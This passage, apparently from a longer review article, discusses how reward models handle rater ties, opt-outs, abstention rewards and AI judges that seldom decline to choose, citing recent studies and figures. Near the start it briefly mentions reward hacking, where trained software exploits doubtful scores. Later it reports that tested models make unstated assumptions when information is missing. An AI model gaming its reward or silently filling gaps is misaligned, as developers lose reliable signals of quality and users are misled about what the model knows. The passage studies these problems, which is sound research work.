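Lowering a pair's weight affects training differently from recording a tie. If the developer multiplies a pair's loss by 0.2, the pair pushes the margin up a fifth as hard but always in the same direction, so with enough training the margin can still become large. A tie pulls the margin back whenever it moves away from zero. The lower weight therefore suits a rater who suspects a large difference but can't confirm it, as with two treatments for a disease. A tie or a small target margin is better for a difference that is certain but tiny, such as a typo.

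Developers can apply the same caution later in training. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a method that reduces the reward wherever human annotations vary widely, so the software gains less from exploiting a doubtful score. The method treats all variation as doubt, even when annotators are sure of their answers but disagree with each other.

A distribution across raters also doesn't help when one rater is torn between a friendly answer and an exact one. Scoring friendliness and precision separately would describe her difficulty better. The developer would still have to decide how much each quality counts, but could do so openly instead of leaving it to whichever rater compared the answers.

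*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) points out that pairwise labels teach a model to rank outputs, not what makes one good, so penalising two bad outputs requires a separate signal. A tie loss would only bring the two scores together, possibly at a high level. A developer could instead treat "both bad" as two separate judgements that an output falls below an acceptable standard, and train the reward model to lower both scores. The lower cut-off in Fang and colleagues' method provides the same kind of information, but here people would provide it.

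When a rater skips a comparison without giving a reason, excluding it from training is safest, because any other treatment would assume a reason. Exclusion is safe only if the skips are spread widely. If raters skip a third of medical prompts and hardly any others, the remaining data will provide little information about medicine, and the developer should find raters who can judge those pairs.

### What respecting an opt-out could mean

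So far, respecting an opt-out has meant not training on a preference margin the rater didn't express. Tie losses, soft labels and exclusion all do this. The aim is modest, and the experiments with artificial ties and split votes support it.

A more cautious developer might want the model to keep its earlier behaviour wherever raters couldn't choose. A tie loss doesn't guarantee this, because it holds the ratio between the two outputs' probabilities roughly steady but lets both rise or fall together. Pang and colleagues discuss a known fault of DPO in which training on two similar answers makes both less likely, including the preferred one.

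A penalty on moving away from the starting point keeps the model near it, and the constant β sets the penalty's strength. With a margin of 1, doubling β from 0.5 to 1 reduces the ideal change in the ratio from a factor of 7.4 to 2.7, and halving the rewards has the same effect. Discounting uncertain rewards is therefore one way to keep a model closer to its old behaviour on particular prompts. This is sensible if the old behaviour was acceptable, but if raters clicked "both bad", it preserves the behaviour they complained about.

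The most ambitious reading is that an opt-out should teach the model to ask what the user meant or to offer alternatives. Researchers have developed methods for training models to admit ignorance. One of them, TruthRL, gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong answer and a fixed amount *a* for admitting uncertainty, according to *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026). If the model's answer is right with probability *p*, answering earns 2*p* − 1 on average, so the model should answer only when *p* is above (1 + *a*)/2. That threshold is 50% if *a* is 0 and 75% if *a* is 0.5. The method in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) also penalizes wrong answers and treats declining to answer as a proper choice.

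Like the payment rule for honest skipping, these methods need an answer key. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) reviews six of them and notes that all use tasks with something to check, such as a missing premise or a verifiable answer. Most preference questions have nothing to check, so success on those tasks doesn't show that a model would learn when to ask a user about tone or length.

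An opt-out also can't teach the model a behaviour that neither answer shows, such as asking a clarifying question. The developer has to write or generate an answer that asks one, and have raters compare it with the others. This is most worthwhile for prompts with several reasonable readings, which caused about a fifth of the disagreements in Zhang and colleagues' sample. For example, one prompt asked the model to pretend to be a database server, and one output described itself as a server while the other displayed a command prompt.

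Offering alternatives suits questions with more than one acceptable answer. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of Malaysia's independence, which could mean 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. They asked 20 Malaysians to judge whether each of three answers to a prompt was acceptable, with three people judging each prompt. At least two answers had majority support on 79% of the 107 prompts, where a forced choice would have kept only one.

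The researchers interpret this as hidden agreement on several valid points of view. The figure is less striking than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of all answers. If each answer had independently had a 65% chance of being accepted, about 80% of prompts would have passed the same test. The study shows that people often accept several answers when the format allows it, but not that they would rather read two answers than one.

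### AI judges that do not decline

An AI judge that always picks a winner removes opt-outs, even if the model it trains would have answered the same question cautiously. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested five models from 2023 and 2024 on about 900 questions that divide people, such as moral dilemmas and whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. Each model answered the questions directly and could agree, disagree or call the question debatable. It also judged pairs of short texts defending opposite sides, with the option to declare a tie.

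The models' answers were fairly neutral, but their verdicts as judges favored one side much more often, especially when they compared the two texts directly. Without an explicit neutral option, GPT-4o's answers usually favored one side too. On the questions with human votes, the judges with the most consistent verdicts matched the divided human answers least well.

A judge can prefer one text without taking its side on the question. Someone undecided about live music can still think that one essay argues better, and the judges did pay attention to reasoning and presentation. The result is still worrying for training, because rewarding the winning text also rewards the opinion in it. Radharapu and colleagues also accept that neutrality is sometimes wrong, and that developers may want a model to take a position on some divisive questions.

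Zhang and colleagues found the same decisiveness with ordinary chatbot answers. On MultiPref, an AI judge named a winner about as often when people had diverged (73.8% of pairs) as when they had agreed (73.1%). It named one in only 42.6% of the pairs that most people had called ties, so it could recognise many equal outputs. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner somewhat less often when people had diverged (57.3%) than when they had agreed (64.6%).

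This can undo attempts to teach a model to ask clarifying questions. When prompts were ambiguous, the judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to answers that covered several readings, but only 6.94 to clarifying questions. Covering several readings may be more useful, since it saves the user a turn. But if a developer has decided that the model should ask, training on this judge's scores will favor the other behavior.

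More recent models also fill gaps instead of declining to answer. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave lists of people's preferences to four models from 2025, then asked questions that the lists sometimes couldn't answer. For example, a person's ranking of four gifts doesn't show whether they would rather have the first and fourth together or the second and third. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an open OpenAI model nearly always chose the set with the top item, even when that was the set's only item and the other set had 20. They seldom mentioned that they were making an assumption.

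Giving the models an explicit option to say that the information was insufficient helped on some tasks but caused errors on others. With partial rankings, the option helped Gemini notice when a question had no answer, but Claude began to choose it for questions that did have one. In a harder task, the models had to match people with partners or goods so that nobody would want to swap. When they could report that no such matching existed, they spotted more of the impossible cases but also gave up on solvable ones. Letting the models write and run programs didn't help with the sets of gifts, because they built the same assumption into the code.

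These results show that adding an "uncertain" option is not enough, though they come from logic problems with known solutions and so don't show how the same models would judge two chatbot answers. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models to choose between values such as privacy and truthfulness, and found that they used such options erratically. When "equal" and "depends" were available, the share of neutral answers ranged from 48% to 100%.

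When models could give neutral answers to these abstract questions, the resulting rankings better matched their forced choices in concrete dilemmas. For one large Llama model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But when models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because few choices remained to rank.

Before replacing human raters with an AI judge, a developer can test the judge on a sample that includes pairs with a clear winner, pairs that people agreed were ties, and pairs that people disagreed about. The judge should rarely decline to choose when there is a clear winner, and often decline on the other pairs. If it declines equally often on all three kinds, its opt-outs reflect the prompt more than the outputs, and the developer should send the close pairs to people.
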